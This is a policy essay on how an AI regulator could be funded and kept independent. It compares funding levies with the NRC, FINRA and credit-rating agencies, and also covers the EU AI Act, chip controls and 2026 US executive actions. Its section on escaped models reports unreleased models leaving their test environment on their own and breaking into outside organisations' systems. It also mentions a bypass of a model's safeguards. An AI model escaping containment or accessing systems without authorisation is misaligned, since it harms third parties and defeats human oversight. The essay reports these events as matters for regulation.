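Fee funding removes one common reason for cutting a regulator's budget, which is to save taxpayers money. If Congress cut $50 million from the NRC's licensing and inspection work, fees would fall by the same amount and taxpayers would save almost nothing. But reactor owners would save $50 million, which gives them a reason to lobby for a smaller regulator. Congress can still make such a cut, because the NRC can spend only what Congress has approved. That approval can also come late. The NRC's 2026 budget became law in late January, almost four months into the financial year.

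A regulator with steady funding can still lose staff. The NRC's 2026 budget grew by $27.4 million, yet the agency expected to lose the equivalent of about 121 full-time employees from its direct safety and licensing work, mostly through resignations. Those losses are the main reason its hourly rate rose, since fewer employees now bill the hours that cover the agency's overheads.

A regulator funded by fees can become dependent on the firms that pay them. This risk is tolerable at the NRC because the fees are compulsory, the law determines how the agency calculates them, and 94 reactors share the bill. An owner who dislikes an inspector's report still owes the same amount. If one reactor closed and the budget stayed the same, each of the other 93 would pay about $60,000 more, an increase of roughly 1%.

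There are far fewer owners than reactors, though. Constellation Energy runs 21 of the 94 reactors, and the five largest operators together run 54. Constellation pays about $123 million a year in fees, or 13% of the NRC's budget.

A similar share was dangerous in banking. Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, supplied 12% to 15% of the income of the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal regulator funded by fees from the institutions it oversaw. A Senate investigation later found that the office's examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years without forcing it to correct them. The bank collapsed in 2008, and Congress voted to abolish the office in 2010. Lenders could also choose their regulator by changing their charter type. Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision this way in 2007.

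Constellation could not reduce the NRC's fee income by selling a plant, because the new owner would owe the same fee. It could deprive the NRC of $6 million by closing a reactor, but it would lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in electricity sales. Concentrated ownership therefore gives a nuclear company little financial power over the regulator, although it does give the company influence in Congress.

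### Five AI developers

Suppose Congress created an AI regulator with a budget of $500 million a year, about half the NRC's and 50 times the maximum Congress set aside for CAISI in 2026. This would pay for 250 specialists at $1 million each and leave $250 million for computing and everything else. If five developers that together spend $100 billion a year on AI funded the regulator in proportion to their spending, each would pay 0.5% of its spending.

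| Developer | Spending on AI | Levy | Share of regulator's budget | Levy if A leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | $200 million | 40% | none |
| B | $30 billion | $150 million | 30% | $250 million |
| C | $15 billion | $75 million | 15% | $125 million |
| D | $10 billion | $50 million | 10% | $83 million |
| E | $5 billion | $25 million | 5% | $42 million |

The companies could easily afford these fees. Developer A would pay 0.5% of its AI spending. If it left and the others had to cover its share, their rate would rise only to 0.83%. Reactor owners already pay more relative to their size. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time and sells power at $50 per megawatt-hour, the annual fee is about 1.5% of revenue.

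The regulator, however, would lose 40% of its income if A left, compared with 0.6% for the nuclear regulator when a reactor closes. The loss would be 40% whether the regulator's budget was $500 million or $50 million, because A's share of the fees equals its share of the five firms' total spending. Even if all five paid equally, losing one would remove a fifth of the budget.

Even if A stayed, a regulator considering whether to suspend A's best model would know that a suspension might reduce A's spending, and with it next year's levy. A law could weaken this link by basing each year's levy on average spending over the previous three years. It could also make the remaining companies cover any shortfall automatically, as the NRC's annual fees do, and build up a reserve. An extra levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million a year, enough to save a full year's budget in five years. Lawmakers could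 still lower the levy to keep a company that threatened to move abroad.

### Plans for an AI version of FINRA

The best-known funding proposals of 2026 borrowed from the regulation of stockbrokers instead of nuclear power. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The firms pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, supervises it.

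Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a framework for an AI equivalent on July 14. It would test models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception, using methods developed with federal agencies and national laboratories. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, says developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the process had been shown to work, developers would have to take part to release a model in the United States. The board would consist of independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, according to SiliconANGLE.

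Hassabis wrote that money for his proposed AI watchdog would "likely mostly come from industry" because the watchdog would need excellent staff and a lot of computing power. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wanted it running before the end of the year.

The Trump administration was considering a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). AI companies had complained about improvised controls. In June, for example, export restrictions led Anthropic to temporarily disable two models. The proposal offered companies more certainty, but it was unclear who would pay for the new body.

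The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials circulated a draft executive order, which then stalled. Li's Chinese article *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic Advance an AI Safety Organisation* attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

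According to Stan (2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*), the three companies now plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The plan does not yet specify what the authority could do to a company that broke the rules. Li adds that the founders have not decided whether the authority would test models itself, and that they expect to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first evaluations.

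On September 29 the White House announced an executive order and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president stressed that he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the government has not withdrawn completely. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, describes an unpublished federal framework as a licensing system for models in all but name.

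The companies' plan keeps the industry funding from Hassabis's framework but drops the federal supervisor, and it has no legal power to make anyone join. Firms must belong to FINRA to do business with the public, and it has more than 3,000 members, so no single firm can cut off its funding. The companies' plan has three voluntary founders, and any one of them could seriously damage it by leaving.

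The chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere has a commercial interest in making this accusation, but rivals would have good reason to distrust standards that three of their competitors had paid for.

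### The credit-rating objection

Nguyen and colleagues compare AI companies that fund their own evaluators with the banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that created a mortgage security chose and paid the agency that rated it, so a strict agency could lose business to a rival. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its highest rating in 2006 later lost that rating.

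The comparison with credit ratings fits some AI arrangements better than others. The damage in credit ratings came from letting issuers both pay the rating agencies and choose among them. Reactor owners also pay their regulator, but they do not choose it. A compulsory AI regulator funded by a fixed levy would likewise give developers no choice. The companies' planned authority might give them one, because it would certify auditors and could let each developer pick its own.

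FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by giving public members a majority on its board, currently 12 to 10. Nguyen and colleagues think public members can still acquire conflicts of interest over time. Under their proposal, only neutral funders outside the industry would pay for the standards that define what counts as safe. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. A single agreement would commit the companies to several years of funding and guarantee access to their models, including internal ones, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

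It makes sense to be strictest about who funds standards, because a lenient standard weakens every later test, not just the evaluation of one model. However, neutral funders are hard to find. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the largest private donors to AI safety research, both invested early in Anthropic. The proposal also leaves unclear who would pay the evaluators, even though developers have an interest in favourable results.

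Accounting suggests a less demanding rule, that industry money can pay for standards if the companies cannot decide who receives it or how much. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work*, recounts how the profession's own bodies ran the international standard-setter until 2001. Its board members then became full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. The United States went further in 2002, when Congress required listed companies to pay a fee that supports the American standard-setter. But thousands of companies pay that fee, so it does not show how to manage when only five companies pay.

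### Levies, public budgets and voluntary payments

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) makes the fullest case for industry funding. Good AI engineers cost roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn, and Congress's annual budgets are unstable. Thomas therefore proposes a private body funded by a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The levy would spread the cost well beyond the frontier developers and also cover foreign and open-weight models running on American machines.

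Computing power is a better tax base than five developers, and existing data centres, like nuclear plants, cannot move. But the base is more concentrated than it looks. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental of computing power. Google also trains frontier models, Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. The law would also have to charge developers for computing in their own data centres, or they could avoid the levy by building more of them.

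Industry funding does not require a private regulator either. The NRC is a government agency that charges fees, which suggests that an AI agency could do the same. Thomas's argument about salaries is stronger, because charging fees does not by itself exempt an agency from federal pay limits.

Voluntary payments give a regulator or evaluator the least independence, because a company can stop paying after an unwelcome finding. Accenture's work for Anthropic has this weakness. With annual appropriations, the regulator depends on politicians rather than directly on the companies, but the companies can lobby those politicians. A fully taxpayer-funded AI agency would also be an easier target for cuts than the NRC, since cutting it would save public money.

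A compulsory levy gives a regulator the most independence when the law sets the formula and the regulator can spend the money without an annual vote. The law sets how the NRC calculates its fees, but Congress must still approve the agency's spending each year. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency gets its money from charges to banks and needs no annual vote, but it sets those charges itself.

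Without an annual vote, however, Congress would lose an ordinary way to correct a regulator that had become wasteful or too strict. Thomas suggests a reasonable compromise. The law would set upper and lower limits for the levy as a percentage of spending on computing, and a supervising agency would approve the budget within those limits. Politicians could still pressure the regulator through that agency, but they could not cut the levy below the lower limit without passing a new law.

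## Models that cross borders

Compulsory levies and licences bind only the companies that a country's law can reach. The owner of a nuclear power station in Ohio cannot escape them, because the station cannot move and sells its electricity to the surrounding grid. But an AI company can serve customers in Ohio from another country, and once it has published a model, people there can run it without the company's help.

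### Exports, fallout and foreign reactors

A company also needs a licence from the NRC to export a reactor, its main components or its fuel from the United States, while the Department of Energy authorises transfers of nuclear know-how. Other supplier countries apply similar rules and agree on which goods to control through the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

The president can overrule the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on nuclear exports. In 1980 the commissioners voted unanimously against sending uranium fuel to India's Tarapur plant, because India would not accept international inspection of all its nuclear sites. President Carter authorised the shipment anyway, and the Senate let his decision stand by a margin of two votes.

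Export licences cannot stop fallout from crossing borders. In April 1986 the explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread radioactive material across Europe. Two days later, before Soviet officials had said anything in public, a worker set off a radiation alarm at a Swedish power station about 1,100 km away. Some British sheep farms remained under restrictions because of the fallout until 2012.

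Governments responded with treaties. A 1986 convention obliges a country to notify others of an accident that could affect them, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety added the national reports and peer review. Neither gives a country power over its neighbour's reactors. In 2016 Germany asked Belgium to shut down two reactors with small flaws in their pressure vessels. Belgium's regulator replied that they met its safety requirements, and the reactors kept running. A year earlier, Switzerland had proposed amending the Convention to make older plants meet newer standards. The members could not agree and instead adopted a declaration without legal force.

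Advice from abroad is an acceptable substitute for binding orders when every reactor already has a national regulator with full power over it. But a country that imports an AI model may be relying on oversight by another country whose regulator has few powers, or that has no regulator at all.

### How a model reaches a country with no developer

Most people use foreign models by sending requests over the internet to the developer's data centres. The government where the developer is based and the government where it sells can both give it orders, but in practice the home government has more control. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*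 (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, three days after launching Fable 5, rather than try to sort the users of a shared cloud service by nationality, according to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*.

No European regulator could reverse that decision, because a regulator in an importing country can forbid a remote service but cannot make a foreign government restore one. Fortune (2026) quotes Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, calling the decision a "wake-up call" about depending on other countries' technology.

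Once a model's weights are published, neither the importing country's government nor the developer's home government can switch the model off. The importing country's regulator can give orders to local businesses that use the model and to cloud companies or online libraries that host it, but it has no practical way to find private copies. The developer's home regulator can act before publication, if it wants to. In 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the home regulator would often be China's.

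These models had spread widely before the June order. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers, though downloads measure interest better than use. The order gave Europeans another reason to switch. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* describes Chinese models run on local machines as a more plausible alternative than bringing Anthropic to Europe, but one that would replace one dependency with another. The new dependency would be milder in one respect, because a Chinese developer could stop publishing new models but could not disable the old ones.

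A thief who copies a model's weights can do everything that a user of an open-weight model can. Regulators have little power over a thief working for a foreign state, so they have to set security rules for developers before a theft happens. The third of RAND's five security levels is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Belfield expects companies to need help from their country's intelligence agencies to reach the highest levels, which protect against states.

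A competitor can also imitate a model by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The regulator in the original developer's country could require the developer to verify customers and watch for bulk collection. Once the imitation exists, only the imitator's regulator can stop its development, and other countries can act only once someone offers it to their citizens.

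### Threats to leave

A company that can move or withhold its products can also put pressure on a regulator through the regulator's government. If ministers believe that the country will lose a new model or a large employer because of a strict ruling, they have a reason to pressure the regulator, whether or not the company would carry out its threat.

In May 2023 Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI could "cease operating" in Europe if the EU went ahead with its AI Act. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, called this "blackmail", according to Malay Mail (2023). Two days after the threat, Altman wrote that the company had no plans to leave, as DW (2023) reported. The Decoder (2023) doubted that OpenAI had ever intended to give up more than 500 million potential customers to Google. OpenAI stayed in Europe after the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

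In 2025, OpenAI's leaders also discussed leaving California in case the state obstructed their plan to restructure the company as a for-profit business. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* reports that a spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move. That October, the state's attorney general agreed to a restructuring that kept the nonprofit in control of the new company, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). OpenAI also committed to staying in California. Both sides made concessions, so it is hard to tell whether the talk of leaving helped the company.

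Companies have been more willing to withhold a product than to leave a market. In 2024 Meta chose not to release new Llama models that could process images in the EU, citing uncertainty about the EU's rules. In 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks after the data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. ChatGPT returned with clearer privacy notices and a way to check users' ages, which gave the regulator much of what it wanted.

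A company can more credibly threaten to delay a product than to leave a market, because a delay costs it less. Outside AI, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada in 2023 rather than pay publishers under a new law, but it kept the rest of its Canadian business. A regulator should therefore worry more about a developer withholding one valuable model than about it leaving a whole continent.

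Developers are also less mobile than their models. After the June order, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, asked the European Commission to explore the "strategic establishment" of Anthropic in the EU, according to Aaj TV's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026). An expert interviewed by DW had doubted that Anthropic could simply move to Europe, since a move might endanger its contracts and its access to cash. Even an unrealistic invitation can affect a regulator, though, because a government that has promised to welcome a company will find it awkward if its own regulator then suspends the company's best model.

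### Access to the European market

A regulator can use the same commercial interest against the company. The EU's AI Act applies to providers anywhere whose models reach users in the bloc, so a company cannot avoid the law by moving its headquarters. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) objects that the Act's reach burdens American companies most, because they are the leading suppliers.

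The European Commission, which houses the EU AI Office, has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026:

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access that can include source code, and appoint independent experts to do it |
| 93 | Request that a company comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
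| 101 | Impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower ceiling of 1% on fines for companies that refuse to provide information or access. But the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 101* applies the 3% ceiling to those refusals too.

Lawyers disagree about how effective the withdrawal power is. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that its strongest sanction is a fine. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission "may request" a restriction, withdrawal or recall, and a company that fails to comply risks a fine under Article 101. Scannell therefore understates the formal power but is right that fines ultimately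 enforce it.

A company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion could be fined at most €1.5 billion. If European sales of one model earned it €2 billion a year in profit and the Commission asked it to withdraw the model for a year, refusing could be cheaper than obeying, unless the Commission fined it again or the dispute drove customers away. The NRC does not depend on this calculation, because it can order a reactor to shut down.

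The Commission also has to build its case with a small staff. Christoph cites a recommendation that the AI Office should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, when the enforcement powers had not yet taken effect. The Commission still prefers to start with technical discussions, and it can make a company's promises binding if they address a serious risk. These discussions may produce changes faster than litigation, but they let a company sell the model while it negotiates.

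Foreign governments can apply pressure too. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs. A regulator that resists a company's threat to leave may then face the threat of tariffs that would hurt the car industry, and it has no mandate to weigh that harm against AI safety.

Controlling market access also works best for large markets. A country of five million people has the same legal right to exclude a model as a large one, but a developer would lose little by staying away. Small countries could gain leverage by acting together or adopting the EU's decisions. Even the EU has little leverage over a developer that gives away its model weights and earns nothing in Europe.

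### Escaped models and the research exemption

The first serious test of these powers involves models that escaped during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment without human direction and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January.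 As of December 6, the Commission said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

The companies' best defence is probably Article 2(8). As reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions.

An accidental escape does not fit the Act's definition of real-world testing well, even if the model attacks a real company. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The Commission has a better argument if the developer was already using the model for its own work. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads Article 2(8) as covering only the period before any deployment, internal or external. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by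 It*, also argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases.

The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". If the exemption covers escapes, he thinks the law needs updating, because the danger begins once the technology exists, even before the company launches it.

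Under the Apollo reading, the outcome may depend on what each company was doing with its model in the weeks before the escape, and the company holds most of the evidence of this. Nuclear law has no comparable gap. The Chernobyl explosion happened during a test of the plant's emergency power supply, and an operating licence covers such tests as well as normal operation. Rules that applied to the developer as a company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, could also cover testing.

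### Chips compared with nuclear material

Models cross borders much more easily than the machines that train them. Hatz describes several proposals that treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that large concentrations of chips are detectable, suppliers can deny chips to a customer, officials can count them, and few companies make them.

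On that last point, chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Belfield, one of the paper's co-authors, notes elsewhere that each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Belfield proposes a treaty under which countries could import the most advanced chips only if international inspectors had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Governments would first give each chip an identity number and enter it in a register. Auditors would then trace the chips' owners and check a random sample of chips for smuggling. Later chips could contain hardware that helps with verification.

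Sastry and co-authors also explain why controlling computing power has limits. Better algorithms and chips steadily reduce the resources needed for a given ability. Some dangerous specialised models need little computing power, and intrusive controls could threaten privacy or concentrate power in a few hands.

Uranium has not become more potent in this way. The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. An equivalent number for chips would keep falling. Suppose training a worrying model takes 10^26 operations, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and the run lasts 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds):

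10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 chips.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 32,000 chips to train would need only about 500 after four years, or six halvings. An inspector would be unlikely to miss 32,000 chips in one place, but 500 would fit in an ordinary data centre. Running the trained model would take even fewer.

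Chip controls could therefore delay new frontier developers and give a regulator leverage over existing ones, but they cannot recall a model that has already been released. They also give most of that leverage to the few countries in the supply chain. Hatz notes that such clubs of countries risk deepening global inequality, and critics make the same complaint about the nuclear regime.

An independent regulator would not automatically hold the leverage either. The NRC votes on nuclear exports before a president can overrule it, whereas the Commerce Department, which licenses American chip exports, answers directly to the president. If chip licences were used to enforce AI safety rules, the safety regulator would need a formal say in them, or trade negotiators could bargain its decisions away.

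### Foreign peer review for AI bodies

Countries can review each other's regulators even if they have no authority over them. According to Christoph, Britain, Japan, South Korea, the United States and the EU already work on shared ways to evaluate models through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network could also organise reviews of the public bodies themselves, as the IAEA does for nuclear regulators.

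A visiting team could ask who can dismiss the head of the regulator, whether a minister has ever delayed a finding, how the regulator handles staff who have worked for developers, and what happens when a company refuses access. Answering these questions would require disclosing few trade secrets. An official under pressure to approve a model would also know that foreign colleagues might later read the file and publish their opinion of it.

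AI bodies could check each other's technical work more directly than nuclear regulators can. For example, Japanese testers could repeat a British evaluation on an identical copy of the model. Foreign testers have already influenced a dispute. A British team found the flaw at issue in the June order, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), although Anthropic called the flaw minor and said that a rival's model had it too.

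Repeating the most sensitive tests would be harder. A review of how a model helps with cyberattacks might expose the attacks, and governments would share that work only with close allies. The reviewers would also come from the same small group of specialists as the people they reviewed, and might hesitate to embarrass future colleagues.

Nuclear reviewers have been too polite before. In 2007, four years before the Fukushima accident, an IAEA team judged Japan's main nuclear regulator effectively independent, even though it was part of the industry ministry. The team suggested only that the law could make this independence clearer. Reviewers of an AI body would do better to look for decisions in which it refused a minister or a developer something important.

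## Dual use and the separation of safety from promotion and security

Nuclear technology, like AI, is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military purposes. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Most reactor fuel contains 3% to 5% uranium-235, and reaching that level takes more than half the work of reaching the roughly 90% used in weapons. Governments could not cleanly separate peaceful from military work on technical grounds, so they assigned the two to different sites and agencies.

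### How governments divided nuclear work

In the United States, the Department of Energy makes and maintains nuclear warheads at its own sites and shares responsibility with the Navy for the reactors in submarines and aircraft carriers. The NRC, created when the Atomic Energy Commission was split up in 1974, licenses commercial power plants and does not build weapons or promote the industry.

Some sites do both civilian and military work. Since 2003 the Watts Bar power station in Tennessee has produced tritium, a gas used in warheads, as well as electricity. A factory in Lynchburg, Virginia, makes fuel for the navy's reactors under an NRC licence. The arrangement still works because the safety question is separate from the military one. For example, the NRC can decide whether tritium production makes Watts Bar less safe without deciding how many warheads the country needs.

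The NRC also mainly controls one hazard, radiation. Other bodies deal with electricity prices, water pollution and most workplace accidents, so a commissioner who refuses a licence only has to defend a judgement about radiation risk.

### One model with many uses

A general-purpose AI model has no equivalent of a civilian nuclear plant that a regulator can license separately. The same model can write a bank's software, advise a patient and search a program for security flaws. Even when the task is finding flaws, a defender who wants to repair one and an attacker who wants to exploit it may make the same request.

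Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, think AI's generality is one reason to abandon the nuclear comparison. They point out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI has uses in almost every sector. Governments already have rules for most of those sectors, from bank loans to weapons testing, and Horowitz and Kahn would rather update these rules than build a new system modeled on the nuclear one.

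Developers have tried to separate uses by controlling who gets which version of a model. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 to selected organisations and developed Claude Fable 5 to bring similar capabilities to the public with more safeguards. But the boundary between the two uses is software. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said the government's June order against the two models arose from a possible way to bypass Fable's safeguards on security work. If such a method works, the public model can do some of what the restricted one does. Nuclear power stations have no equivalent weakness, because rewording a request cannot turn one into a weapons plant.

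### Narrow and broad mandates

Lawmakers who want an AI regulator with a single safety mandate therefore have to define its job by the harms it should prevent. They could name a few severe ones. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists five areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
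- hacking;
- the automation of AI research;
- harmful manipulation, including foreign influence campaigns;
- autonomy, including the loss of human control.

The rules would apply only to developers that had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and had trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations. The statute would list the original five areas, so the regulator could add areas but not remove any, and an official could not quietly narrow the mandate to help a favoured company.

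The alternative is to make the regulator responsible for AI safety in general. Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which patients a doctor should see first. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration may already regulate the software as a medical device, and civil rights officials may investigate if it disadvantages some groups. A general AI regulator would have to share the case with both. If the agencies disagreed, someone above them, probably in the White House, would have to settle the dispute.

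| | Narrow mandate | Broad mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Prevent a few named severe harms | Prevent harm from AI generally |
| Main overlap | Security and intelligence agencies | Regulators of medicine, finance, employment and other sectors |
| Reason for refusing a model | Evidence of a named danger | A balance of many harms and benefits |
| Likely route for pressure | Claims of military need or secrecy | Disputes between departments that politicians settle |
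| Likely gap | A serious harm that nobody listed | Rare disasters that routine complaints crowd out |

With a narrow mandate, the regulator is more independent of economic departments, because it does not have to weigh a severe danger against jobs or cheaper services, but it is less independent of the security agencies. Those agencies already work on three of ARI's five areas (weapons, hacking and foreign manipulation) and hold secret information about them. A broad mandate would dilute their influence, but the regulator would have to balance so many aims that it could defend almost any decision, including one made under pressure.

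The narrow version is better for independence, provided the law specifies what happens when the regulator and a security agency disagree. The law also needs precise terms. The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, found that OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law bases several duties on "severe risk" without defining the term. Under the blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. Eight days after the blueprint came out, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

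ARI would also let senior officials stop a dangerous activity in an emergency. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Early court review would make it harder to use safety as a pretext. But ARI suggests the Department of Commerce as one possible home for these powers. Commerce also promotes American business, so giving it this work could recreate the AEC's conflict of interest, even under a narrow safety law.

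### The June order on testing models

In May 2026 the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch President Trump sign an order on testing advanced models, then cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had telephoned the president that morning, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks reportedly told him the industry feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement and slow American companies. Trump told reporters he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China.

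Days earlier, however, more than 60 of the president's own supporters, including Steve Bannon, had urged him to make testing compulsory. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft was about as mild as such an order could be. They accepted that its 90-day review period would delay companies that took part, but thought the danger of cyberattacks justified the delay.

Trump signed a version on June 2 as Executive Order 14409. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), shortens the government's early access to at most 30 days. It makes promoting AI innovation and security a single policy, and no agency is given safety as its only task. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American government systems, decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, based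 on a classified test of their hacking abilities.

Companies take part voluntarily, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. The order also has the government help developers choose the "trusted partners" that get a model early, and help hospitals, banks and utilities obtain security tools, including such models where appropriate. These are sensible ways to strengthen defences, but they mean that the officials who assess a model may also be helping to distribute it.

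### Limits on Anthropic's and OpenAI's releases

Ten days after the voluntary scheme began, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Around 100 organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos 5 a few days before officials lifted the ban on June 30. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that officials lifted it after the company agreed to look for security risks proactively.

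In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 companies received the preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

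The government had a reasonable motive for wanting a staggered release, since a short delay can let defenders repair flaws first. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that officials wanted intelligence agencies to find threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

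The administration lifted the limits on GPT-5.6 in early July, but an official denied that OpenAI had received clearance. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). That accurately describes the June 2 order, but it is a less convincing account of what happened, because Commerce had just forced a competitor's models off the market and OpenAI had good reason to take a request seriously.

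Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who co-wrote the proposal to regulate developers as companies, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the scheme had become compulsory licensing in practice. He wrote that nobody, including the officials who gave approval, knew what a company had to do to get it. Ball was about to join OpenAI, which had an interest in faster releases. But he considered the government's safety concerns serious and legitimate, and blamed officials who had spent the previous year playing them down. He wants national security agencies to keep testing models for threats they understand, and specialised private auditors, certified by the government, to check the developers.

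Both companies regained permission to sell their models within three weeks. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the government resolved its concerns quickly or gave way to commercial pressure.

### The government as promoter and customer

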